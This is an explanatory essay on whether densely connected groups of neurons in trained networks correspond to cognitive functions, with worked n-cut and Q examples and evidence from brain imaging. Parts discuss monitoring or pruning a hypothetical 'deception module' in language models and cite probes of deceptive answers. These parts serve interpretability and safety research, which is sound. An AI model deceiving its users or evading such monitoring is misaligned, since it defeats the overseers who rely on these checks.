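# Do structural modules in neural networks match functional modules of cognition, and what would that mean for interpretability?

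## What does the claim say, and why would it matter?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that work fairly independently of one another. Engineers design it into cars and software, and biologists find it in bodies and brains. It is harder to judge in artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, because their inner workings come from training and aren't written by hand. Researchers would like to know whether training leaves a network with distinct parts, whether each part has its own job, and whether people already have names for those jobs, such as using language, planning or deceiving.

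Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network gets from its input to its output. This would be easier if the network had recognisable parts. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect the modules of a modular system one at a time and then combine what she learns about each. In a forum post the same year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo took the idea further, arguing that if a network's parts correspond to kinds of thinking, people might be able to find and remove the part responsible for an unwanted kind without decoding what the network is thinking.

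### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −3. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2. Many networks use a function that turns every negative sum into zero, so on this input the neuron's activation is 0 and it adds nothing to the sums that later neurons compute.

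A weight is the strength of one connection. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody assigns a role to any neuron. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Researchers can therefore study the weights without running the network, but activations exist only while it is processing an input.

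Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer gives the answer. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Because all of these connections exist at the start of training, any division of the network into groups must come from their strengths.

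Large language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the two blocks inside each layer. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block, a small MLP, then works on each token separately. Researchers call its neurons feed-forward or MLP neurons. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which patterns in the token's numbers activate it, and another that determines what it adds to those numbers when active.

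Both blocks literally add their output to the token's running list, known as the residual stream, and leave what was there in place. A neuron near the end of the stack can therefore use something that a neuron near the beginning put there, with no direct wire between them. This makes it less obvious in a transformer than in a plain MLP what should count as a connection.

### Ablation and circuits

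Researchers learn what a neuron contributes by interfering with it. In an ablation, they run the network with the activations of chosen neurons set to zero or to an average value, and measure how the output changes. If the network can no longer do sums, those neurons mattered for sums. A gentler method, patching, replaces the neuron's activation with one from a different run of the network. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2022, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how a language model produces "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" until the model was much less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to find where doing so brought the answer back.

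Researchers doing this kind of work often look for a circuit, the set of components that causally produce a network's behaviour on a given task. They test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. In GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, researchers have traced a circuit that completes "The official language of France is" with "French". It is a sparse set of attention and feed-forward components spread across many layers.

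A circuit is specific to one task, as the researcher poses it, so it is narrower than what most people mean by a module for language or planning. If the same neurons appeared in the circuits for many language tasks but not in those for arithmetic, it would be reasonable to call them a language module.

### Two kinds of module, and two ways to get them

The word "module" has two meanings here, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing them up. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues use this definition, and they stress that it depends only on the learned weights, not on what the neurons do or which inputs activate them. A functional module is a group of neurons that does a distinct job, however they are connected.

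In a company, forty people who phone each other all day and rarely phone anyone else form a structural module. An outsider could find them in the telephone records without knowing what the company sells. The people who run the payroll form a functional module. Whether they share an office or work in three different cities, salaries stop if they all fall ill. The two kinds of module need not match. The forty callers could be the company football team, with no common task at work, and the payroll clerks could each handle one branch and never speak to each other.

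Functional modules need a different kind of evidence, usually from ablation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) look for the neurons that causally matter to each of many tasks and compare these groups of neurons across tasks, rather than starting from the wiring. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use a standard from the study of brain damage. Ablating one part of the network's activity must impair one computation and spare another, and ablating a second part must do the reverse.

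Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, call the relationship between structural and functional modularity an open question. They compare modularity to artistic beauty, which people value without being able to define it. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) says that the study of biological networks has implicitly assumed that structural modularity is enough to produce functional modularity, and that researchers have recently challenged this assumption.

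Modules also differ in where they come from. Designers can build separate parts into a network, which is called architectural modularity, or modules can form during training in a network built without them, which is called emergent modularity. Similarly, a firm can set up departments before hiring anyone, or it can put thirty people in one room with no job titles and find a year later that the same four always deal with the suppliers. Saha and colleagues describe two separate lines of research, one that builds modular structure in and one that checks whether it appears without being built in.

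The most common architectural example is the mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a routing function that sends each input to only a few of them. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) warn in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that this separation does not guarantee that the experts acquire meaningful roles, since they can all end up doing the same work.

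Designers can also decide in advance where a module is and what it is for. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give a language model switchable modules for dangerous knowledge. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, the method adds neurons to every layer and sorts them into groups, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text concerns virology, the model can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the virology group's weights.

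Some systems fall between architectural and emergent modularity. *EMO* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model trained so that all the tokens in a document draw on a shared pool of experts. The architecture separates the experts, but their specialities emerge during training, without human labels for which subjects belong together.

### Ngo's argument

Ngo's 2021 post is about the emergent kind. He started from the brain, where neuroscientists have mapped many skills to particular regions, though he softened his opening lines after commenters objected that he had relied too heavily on the comparison. He conceded that knowing where a skill is located often explains little about how it works, but said it makes the follow-up research much easier.

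Ngo used "module" to mean a group of neurons that carries out a particular function. The group could be large, like the human visual system, or small and specialised. He did not require it to be isolated from the rest of the mind's knowledge, as philosophers sometimes do. For Jerry Fodor, who made the term famous in the philosophy of mind, modules were typically isolated in this way, which is why an optical illusion persists even after someone has explained it.

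He thought that if functional modules exist, people will probably be able to identify them from the structure of the connections, though he noted that a module's neurons could in theory be scattered across the whole network with only weak links between them. Structural modules are interesting for safety because, if he is right, people could use the wiring to locate the network's functions.

The conditional claim is that if structural modules do implement functional ones, people who know which types of cognition they want an AI system to avoid might be able to locate and remove the modules responsible. Ngo's examples of such cognition were goal-directed agency and deception. He considered this aim much more achievable than reading a network's specific thoughts. He has a point, since a brain scan can show that the language regions are active without revealing the sentence. Similarly, fairly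 crude monitoring might be enough to show that a deception module had become active, even if nobody could tell what the lie was about. He proposed removing a module by setting its weights to zero, which he called module pruning.

Members of a project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had a similar hope about goals. In their *Introduction*, they asked whether the goals inside an agent are often submodules, and whether training could encourage this and so make the goals easier to modify and control.

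Ngo called the evidence mixed on whether structural modules correspond to functions. The supporting evidence he cited was the circuits with understandable functions that Chris Olah and colleagues had found in 2020, and the effects of brain lesions in humans and other animals. He cited polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as evidence against it. He described some of his suggestions for using modules as highly speculative, and wrote that people should be "very uncertain" whether advanced AI systems will have modules that correspond directly to the skills people care about.

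Laid out in order, the argument has four links:

1. Trained networks contain structural modules.
2. These modules carry out functions.
3. The functions match human categories, such as language, planning or deception.
4. People can then find the modules, watch them or remove them.

Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A network might contain densely connected groups that have no distinct function. Filan and colleagues note that any unevenness in the weights can make a network easier to divide, and the resulting groups need not have different functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) report that structural modularity did not in general guarantee specialization in their toy networks.

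Even if the groups do have functions, they may be ones that no psychologist would have listed. A language model learns by predicting text, and for that purpose it might help to handle contracts, recipes and computer code in one group, because all of them follow rigid formats. Deception might have no group of its own. Lying takes language, some grasp of the truth and a guess about what the listener believes, and a network could assemble these from parts that it also uses for honest conversation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model's representations of the truth, and of the intention to deceive, sit in particular parts of the system or are spread throughout it.

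Even a clearly separated deception module might be of limited use. Monitoring it would help only if its activity reliably indicated that the network was deceiving someone. Removing it would be harder, because the rest of the network would have to keep working and the ability would have to stay gone when engineers trained the model further. Ngo expected that cutting out a large part of a network would damage abilities people want to keep, but he hoped that retraining could restore them without fully recreating the module.

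Doubts about the separate links add up quickly. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

But if an early link in the chain fails, some later links could still hold. Ngo needed structural modules mainly to find functional ones, and there are other ways to look for those. Han and colleagues search for function directly, by changing the activity of neurons and measuring the damage. If that works, people could watch or remove a functional module even if it has no distinctive pattern of connections. An ablation study can therefore succeed without showing whether the first two links hold. Weights alone can show that a network contains structural modules, but showing that those modules have functions requires measuring both the weights and the effects of ablation for the same groups of neurons.

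## How are structural and functional modules defined and measured?

To look for structural modules, researchers treat the network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines of different strengths. Filan and colleagues make each neuron a point and each weight a line. The strength of a line is the weight's absolute value, so a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that strongly excites it. The lines have no direction, although signals in an MLP travel only forwards. According to Amer and Maul's *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), most researchers ignore direction for simplicity.

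Dividing such a graph into groups is easy, but judging how good a division is can be hard. The two usual scores are n-cut and Q.

### Scoring a division: n-cut and Q

The n-cut, short for normalized cut, compares the connection weight that crosses each group's boundary with the group's total connection weight, and adds up the results:

n-cut = cut₁/vol₁ + cut₂/vol₂ + … + cutₖ/volₖ

The number of groups is k. For group 1, cut₁ is the total weight of connections between its members and the rest of the network. Its volume, vol₁, is the sum of its members' degrees. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its connections, so a connection between two members counts twice in the volume, once at each end. A low n-cut means little weight crosses between groups.

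In a small example network, neurons a and d are in one layer and b and c are in the next. The weights are ab = 3, cd = 3 and ac = 1, and b and d have no connection. The degrees are 4 for a and c, and 3 for b and d. If we group a with b and c with d, only the connection ac crosses the boundary. Each group has a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. If we group a with c and b with d instead, both strong connections cross. The volumes are 8 and 6, and the n-cut is 6/8 + 6/6 = 1.75.

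Filan and colleagues give a more intuitive reading of the n-cut. If you pick a group at random, then pick one of the connection ends attached to its members, with heavier connections more likely to be picked, the chance that the connection leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. In the example, this chance is 1 in 7 for the good grouping and 7 in 8 for the bad one.

Q measures how much more weight lies inside the groups than chance would put there. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, shows that the same formula works whether connections are simply present or absent or have different strengths. For each group, one calculates

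inside/m − (vol/2m)²

and Q is the sum over all groups. Here m is the weight of all the connections in the network, and "inside" is the weight of those that join two members of the group. The subtracted term is the share of weight that would fall inside the group if the connections were random but every neuron kept its degree.

In the example, m is 7. Grouping a with b and c with d gives 3/7 − (7/14)² for each group, so Q is about 0.36. Grouping a with c and b with d gives 1/7 − (8/14)² for the first group and 0 − (6/14)² for the second, so Q is about −0.37.

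The subtraction is needed because, as Amer and Maul explain, a score that only counted the weight inside groups would be highest when all the neurons were in one big group. Newman writes that a Q of zero means a division is no better than chance, and that values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good one. The maximum is 1 in principle, but Béna and Goodman note that it is only 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size. With two such groups Q can't exceed 0.5, so 0.36 is fairly high.

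The chance baseline can either keep each neuron's number of connections, called its degree, or scatter the connections evenly over all pairs of neurons. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) recommends keeping the degrees, because in many real networks a few nodes have far more connections than the rest.

### Finding the groups

Four neurons can form two groups in only seven ways, so one could try them all. For fifty neurons there are more than 500 trillion ways. Nobody knows a method that always finds the division with the lowest n-cut in a reasonable time, so researchers use an approximation, spectral clustering. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out several versions. The one that Filan and colleagues use goes as follows:

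1. Write the connection weights as a table, A, with one row and one column for each neuron. Make a second table, D, with the neurons' degrees on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtract to get the graph Laplacian, L = D − A.
2. Solve the equation Lu = λDu, and keep the k solutions with the smallest values of λ. Each solution u, an eigenvector, is a list with one number for every neuron.
3. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, so that every neuron becomes a point in space.
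4. Group the points with k-means. This method places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

This works because of how L relates λ to the connections between neurons. Each solution assigns a number to every neuron. If we multiply each connection's weight by the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, the sum of these products is low for solutions with small λ, which requires strongly connected neurons to have similar numbers.

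For the four-neuron network, the solution with λ = 0 gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't help separate them. The next solution gives 3 to a, 4 to b, −3 to c and −4 to d. The sum is 3 × 1² for ab, 3 × 1² for cd and 1 × 6² for ac, or 42 in total. The bad grouping, with 3 for a and c and −4 for b and d, would give a sum of 294. After step 2, a and b are therefore close together on the positive side and c and d on the negative side, so k-means separates the two pairs easily.

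The researcher has to choose k, the number of groups, in advance. Filan and colleagues used 12 for their main results. Amer and Maul object that methods of this type will divide a graph into as many groups as requested, even when the groups don't reflect its real structure. Researchers who maximise Q don't have to choose k, because the optimisation determines the number of groups, but that search is also too hard to do exactly.

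### Why a score needs a comparison

A network with no real groups can still have a high Q, because there are so many ways to divide it that some division will score well by chance. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, studied graphs in which every pair of points had the same chance of a connection. In a graph of this kind with 200 points and a 2% chance for each pair, the best division typically has seven groups with about 36 connections inside each, compared with about 8 in a randomly chosen division. By the paper's formula, the best division has a Q of roughly 0.5, well above Newman's 0.3.

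For this reason Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with shuffled versions of itself. Shuffling moves the weights in each layer to random positions within that layer, which keeps their values but removes any pattern that training produced in their arrangement. They cluster 50 shuffled networks and count how many have an n-cut as low as the trained network's. If none does, the p-value is just under 0.02. They also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the average of the shuffled ones.

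A network has absolute clusterability if its n-cut is low, and relative clusterability if its n-cut is low compared with those of the shuffled networks. The difference matters most after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, because a network with few remaining connections is often easy to divide wherever those connections are. Relative clusterability is better evidence for structural modules, since the shuffled networks differ from the original only in how their weights are arranged.

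A score can still be misleading. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest of the network. They retrained those networks because the scores gave little information about how most of the network was organised.

### Measuring what a group does

To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers ablate it, probe it or look for correlations in its activity. Béna and Goodman applied all three methods to the same small networks, which makes the methods easy to compare. Each network had two groups of neurons and received images of two handwritten digits. It had to report one of the digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. If the groups were fully specialized, each would handle a different digit.

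For the ablation measure, Béna and Goodman trained a single readout to identify both digits from the combined activity of the two groups. They then blanked out one group and checked which digit the readout could no longer identify. They counted a group as specialized in the left digit if blanking it out prevented the readout from identifying that digit but not the other. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what ablation can prove.

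A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical information in numerical representations of words. Béna and Goodman trained their probes on one group's output at a time. They counted a group as specialized in the left digit if a probe could identify that digit from the group's output but did no better than chance on the right one.

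The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a probe on the first group identifies the left digit 91% of the time and the right digit 19% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, so rescaling accuracy to put guessing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 1 turns these figures into 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the second group shows the reverse pattern, the network scores 0.8. If probes on each group identify both digits equally well, the network scores 0, however accurate the probes are.

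Successful probing shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested for this by training probes on control tasks whose answers had nothing to do with the network's knowledge of language, so only the probe could learn them. A probe that does well on such a task can memorise answers, so its success on a real task is weaker evidence about the network. For identifying parts of speech, simple probes were about as accurate as MLP probes and less able to memorise.

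This matters for Ngo's hope of spotting deception. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers trained a probe to distinguish truthful from deceptive answers about facts. They broke the model's activations into components, changed the ones the probe relied on, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Many of these components were signs of the behaviour rather than causes of it. Such signs could still help someone monitor the model, but removing them wouldn't stop the deception.

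Correlation measures compare a group's activity across inputs, without using a classifier or damaging the network. Béna and Goodman kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how similar the group's activity remained. If the activity barely changed, the group was mainly responding to the digit that stayed the same. All three measures showed broadly the same trends in these toy networks, which is some evidence that specialization is a real property and not a by-product of one method.

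In large language models, researchers can use correlated activity to find groups in the first place. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each of many texts. Their algorithm sorts both into modules, each consisting of some neurons and the texts that activate them most. It scores a grouping higher when activity within modules is strong. It also favors modules of similar size, because otherwise the method can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to a module where it improves the score, then does the same with the texts, until no move helps.

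Yu and colleagues deliberately simplify by assigning every neuron to exactly one module. The modules therefore cannot overlap, and the algorithm always returns the requested number of modules, so the neat separation is not evidence that the model itself is organized that way. Neurons may also be active together because the texts are similar, rather than because the neurons share a function. Han and colleagues tested for a similar problem in their own study by checking whether the similarity of the prompts alone would produce the same groups.

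The neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson point out that a picture of a car's speedometer reveals little about what makes the car move, a warning about activity measures that Béna and Goodman repeat.

### Two meanings of "function"

Grouping neurons by what makes them active, as correlation does, can give different groups from grouping them by their effect on the output, as ablation does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found this in *Clustering units in neural networks*, though they had expected the groups to match.

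They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Within each layer, they measured how similar every pair of neurons was, then grouped the neurons by maximising Q, with similarity in place of connection weight. They did this for each of eight definitions of similarity. Four "upstream" definitions were based on the neurons' responses to inputs, such as whether two neurons' activations rose and fell together from image to image. The other four, called "downstream", were based on the neurons' effects, such as whether changes in two neurons moved the network's answers in the same direction.

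The upstream definitions mostly produced groupings of neurons similar to one another, as did the downstream definitions, but there was little agreement between the two families. This gap was slightly wider in 500 untrained networks, so training didn't create it.

A "functional module" can be a group of neurons that respond to the same things or a group that have the same effects. These two definitions can group neurons differently, just as two employees might read the same customer complaints but do different things with them, one issuing refunds and the other compiling statistics for the board. Monitoring deception requires neurons whose activity reliably accompanies it, while removing it requires finding the neurons that cause it, and these may be different neurons.

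Lange and colleagues also found that a high Q does not necessarily indicate a division of labour. The score rose most in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They concluded that dropout had turned neurons into near-copies of one another, so that if one was off, another could supply the same information. Such copies cluster very well, but most people would not call a group of redundant neurons a module.

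These networks were small and their task was simple, and Lange and colleagues admit it isn't obvious that recognising digits has a modular solution. The disagreement may be smaller in large language models. Still, researchers who report functional modules should say which meaning they intend.

### Fodor's modules, and what the claim about networks needs

Fodor's definition of a module is much stricter than Ngo's. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described mental modules by nine features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), which its author revised in July 2025, explains that a system counts as modular if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. Ngo's argument needs only a few:

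| Fodor's feature | What it means | Does Ngo's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow subject | Yes, for monitoring |
| Mandatory operation | It runs automatically when the right input arrives | No, though it would make monitoring more reliable |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate steps are closed to consciousness | No |
| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less | No |
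| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind | No |
| "Shallow" outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general | No |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has circuitry of its own | Partly: people must be able to find the neurons |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare other systems | Yes, for removal |
| Characteristic development | It matures on an innate schedule | No |

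Fodor considered encapsulation, the isolation that Ngo did not require, more or less essential to a module. An encapsulated system for understanding speech could use only the sounds that reach it and its own store of grammar, not anything else the listener knows. Critics doubt that perception is encapsulated. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a noise hid the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". They heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange, which suggests that hearing draws on context.

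Fodor applied his definition only to perception and language. He thought that reasoning and decision-making could not be modular, because anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe. A fact about botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. Ngo's two main examples, goal-directed agency and deception, belong to the part of the mind where Fodor expected no modules.

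Other theorists, most thoroughly Peter Carruthers, defend the massive modularity hypothesis, which holds that the whole mind is modular, including planning. One of his arguments is that evolution builds complex systems gradually, so it must be able to change one part without upsetting the rest. Critics reply that evolution can't alter every trait separately. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental processes as the body's left-right symmetry. To make the hypothesis plausible, Carruthers gives up encapsulation in Fodor's sense and requires only that a module cannot use *all* the information outside it. Some of his allies require even less and count any functionally specialized mechanism as a module.

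Ngo's use of the word is close to this loosest version. He can therefore accept Fodor's argument about reasoning and still hope for a planning module, as long as that module can use information from the rest of the network. But such a module is harder to remove cleanly, because other parts of the network may also depend on it.

A structural module doesn't have to be encapsulated. Encapsulation limits what comes into a system, whereas n-cut counts weight in both directions. Weak connections can also carry important information. In Béna and Goodman's digit task, each group can do its share if the only information it gets about the other's digit is whether that digit is odd or even.

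### Two cases where structure and function come apart

A language model could contain fifty neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. Spectral clustering would find the group, and the n-cut would be lower than in any of the shuffled networks. But ablating these neurons might make the model slightly worse at translation, arithmetic, chess and every other task tested, and probes might extract a little information about every subject from the group's activity. The group would then be a strong structural module with no specialized function, so pruning it would not remove a particular skill.

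Fifty other neurons might be scattered over thirty layers, with hardly any direct connections between them. If ablating them lowered the model's arithmetic score from 90% to 10% and left its other scores unchanged, they would form a functional module by the downstream definition. But spectral clustering might put them in a dozen different groups, each filled with neurons unrelated to arithmetic. The researcher could remove the model's arithmetic ability by switching off these fifty neurons, but the pattern of connections wouldn't help her find them.

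## How closely do structure and function match in the human brain?

Ngo expected people to find an artificial network's functions from its connections, much as he thought neuroscientists do with brains. Neuroscientists usually measure function and connections with different scans. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, so it can show what a patch of brain responds to. Diffusion MRI tracks the direction of water movement, which tends to follow bundles of nerve fibres, so it can show roughly which patches are connected. Both scans are coarse. Betzel (2020) writes in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* that a voxel, the smallest unit of such a scan, contains about a million neurons.

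### Four networks with different jobs

Many brain areas respond slightly more to one thing than to another, which is weak evidence of specialization. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, requires a face region to respond much more strongly to faces than to anything else, not just more strongly to faces than other regions do. A short scan, called a localizer, finds the region in one person, for instance by comparing responses to faces and objects. Further scans measure how that region responds to many other things. No other kind of object produces more than half the face region's response to faces. Kanwisher's group found similar regions for places and bodies, and each of the three is in roughly the same location in virtually every healthy person.

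Recognizing faces and places involves perception. To study language and reasoning in language models, Han and colleagues used four human brain networks as their template.

The language network consists of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. In 2010 Kanwisher reported that researchers still disagreed about whether any region was specialized for language. Studies of brain damage suggested that some regions were, but imaging studies kept finding that language activated the same areas as other abilities. She suspected that the imaging results were misleading, because most studies averaged scans across people whose language areas lay in slightly different positions. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) analyzed each person's scans separately in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. They found that Broca's area, which Paul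 Broca linked to speech in 1861, contains tissue that responds specifically to language, surrounded by tissue that responds to many kinds of task. Averaging scans across people would blur the two together.

Researchers usually locate a person's language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of pronounceable nonsense words. According to a review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), *The language network as a natural kind*, this network responds to spoken, written and signed language, and also when people speak or type. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, add that its response doesn't depend on one particular task. In the 2024 review's comparison, the network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any other input or activity. It responds little or not at all to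 arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and music.

The effects of brain damage are consistent with this. When an injury affects little besides the language areas, people lose much of their ability to understand and produce language, but they can still do mathematics, reason, follow music and work out what others are thinking. Damage to the multiple demand network, described below, impairs reasoning but leaves people able to use language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, base part of their argument on this double dissociation.

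Small injuries to the language network often cause only brief problems. Lasting problems usually require extensive damage to several areas and to the fibres beneath them, which Fedorenko and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. If a module in an artificial network were similarly redundant, pruning half of it might leave the ability it supports largely intact.

A brain network can also be active during a task that doesn't require it. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network to some degree, but people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do it normally.

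The multiple demand network lies mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides. In almost any kind of task, it responds more strongly to harder versions than to easier ones. Logic, code and arithmetic all activate it, whether the arithmetic is presented in digits or in words. It responds very little when people just read or listen to sentences. Han and colleagues match this network with "formal reasoning", their category for arithmetic, logic and code. The network is also involved in remembering locations and learning new tasks, so its role is broader than that label.

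Damage to this network is associated with a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the link is not straightforward. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compares 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people, using a standard test of abstract patterns. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. This counts against the view that the parietal half of the network matters as much as the frontal half. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report that loss of fluid intelligence predicts how badly patients do on several classic laboratory tests of mental control, but not on a task closer to everyday life.

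The theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone knows, believes or wants. Its best-studied part is where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. Kanwisher describes how Rebecca Saxe and colleagues found this region in hundreds of people. It responds strongly to stories about a character's thoughts, but not to descriptions of the character's appearance, hunger or thirst. In one test, people gave identical answers to identical stimuli, and the region was more active when they believed the answers concerned another person's knowledge, so differences in wording or pictures can't explain the result. The 2024 review reports that even severe damage to language can leave social reasoning intact, which shows that the two are separate but not which areas social reasoning needs. Of the four networks, this one comes closest to Ngo's example of deception, but good teaching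 requires it just as much.

The evidence for an intuitive physics network is weaker. In 2016 Jason Fischer and colleagues showed people videos of unstable towers of blocks during fMRI. The viewers either predicted which way a tower would fall or judged which of two colours was more common in it. Some frontal and parietal areas responded more during the physical predictions, but these areas overlapped with the multiple demand network, especially the parts involved in planning actions and using tools. The border between physical and formal reasoning, which Han and colleagues treat as separate domains, is therefore less clear in the brain than the border around language. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* recently introduced a 14-minute scan that finds nine kinds of region in each person, including regions for language, theory of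 mind and general mental effort, but none for intuitive physics.

### Do the networks match the names?

Researchers who choose the categories in advance may find only what they expected. Kanwisher worried about this because Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, had proposed separate faculties for people and places two centuries earlier, without real evidence. Her group therefore used an algorithm to find common patterns of response without giving it the images' categories. The five most robust patterns included selective responses to faces, places and bodies.

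Most categories of object don't have their own brain region. When Kanwisher and Paul Downing tested 20 kinds of object, including snakes, tools, food and cars, they again found the regions for faces, places and bodies, but no others. A category evidently doesn't get its own region just because it is important in daily life.

The language network also matches what we call language only roughly. It responds as strongly to unrelated sentences as to a connected paragraph, so following a story must depend on other areas. Grammar and word meaning, which linguists often study separately, share the whole network. An artificial network could also have a recognisable group for language but no separate groups for many of the abilities that people distinguish within language.

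### Can the wiring predict the function?

The evidence so far concerns function, and the best evidence linking it to wiring comes from studies of reading. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, probably too short a time for evolution to produce a brain region for reading. Yet most literate people have a small area, the visual word form area, that responds to letters. Kanwisher's group found that it responded strongly to Hebrew in people who could read it and weakly in those who couldn't. Experience determines which scripts activate the area but doesn't explain why it forms in about the same place in different people.

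In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues tested whether the brain's connections predict where a function will develop. They scanned children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8, when they could. From a child's pattern of connections at 5, they could predict where the visual word form area would be at 8. The children's brain responses at 5 did not show the area's later position, so the distinctive wiring was there before the function.

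This supports Ngo's idea that connections can reveal function, but it isn't evidence for structural modules in Filan and colleagues' sense. Saygin's team based the prediction on each patch's connections to the rest of the brain, not on strong connections within a group. An n-cut doesn't depend on where a group's outside connections go, so it would discard the information used for the prediction.

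Structure and function match less closely across the whole brain. Neuroscientists compare structural connectivity, a map of nerve fibres, with functional connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity of two areas rises and falls together. The term "functional connectivity" is confusing because correlated activity is not a physical connection and does not prove that two areas share a function.

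Fibres do influence these correlations. Betzel describes an experiment in which O'Reilly and colleagues cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain in macaque monkeys. Activity in the two halves then became less correlated.

The correlations are harder to predict from the fibres. Detailed simulations of groups of neurons, connected according to a fibre map, produce correlations only modestly similar to the real ones. Simpler models, which estimate how easily a signal could travel between two areas, tend to do better. Wiring may matter less than their success suggests, because nearby areas are more likely both to have fibres between them and to be active at the same time. But diffusion scans fail to trace some fibres correctly, so poor maps may account for part of the mismatch.

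Correlated activity is a better guide to function. Cory Shain's study *A language network in the individualized functional connectomes* used it to group brain areas in 1,199 people doing all kinds of tasks, and found a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes that was selective for language. According to Stanford University (2026), the network was detectable even when people were resting, doing a puzzle or listening to music. In *Situating the left-lateralized language network*, researchers also used correlations to pick out a candidate network, then found that meaningful sentences activated it while neighbouring networks responded minimally or became less active.

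The pattern extends beyond language. Crossley and colleagues, whose study Betzel reviews, grouped brain areas by how their activity correlated at rest and, separately, by which ones became active in the same experiments. The two groupings matched closely.

These studies resemble Yu and colleagues' grouping by activity more than Filan and colleagues' grouping by weights. Brain research therefore gives more reason to look for functions in a network's activations than in its weights.

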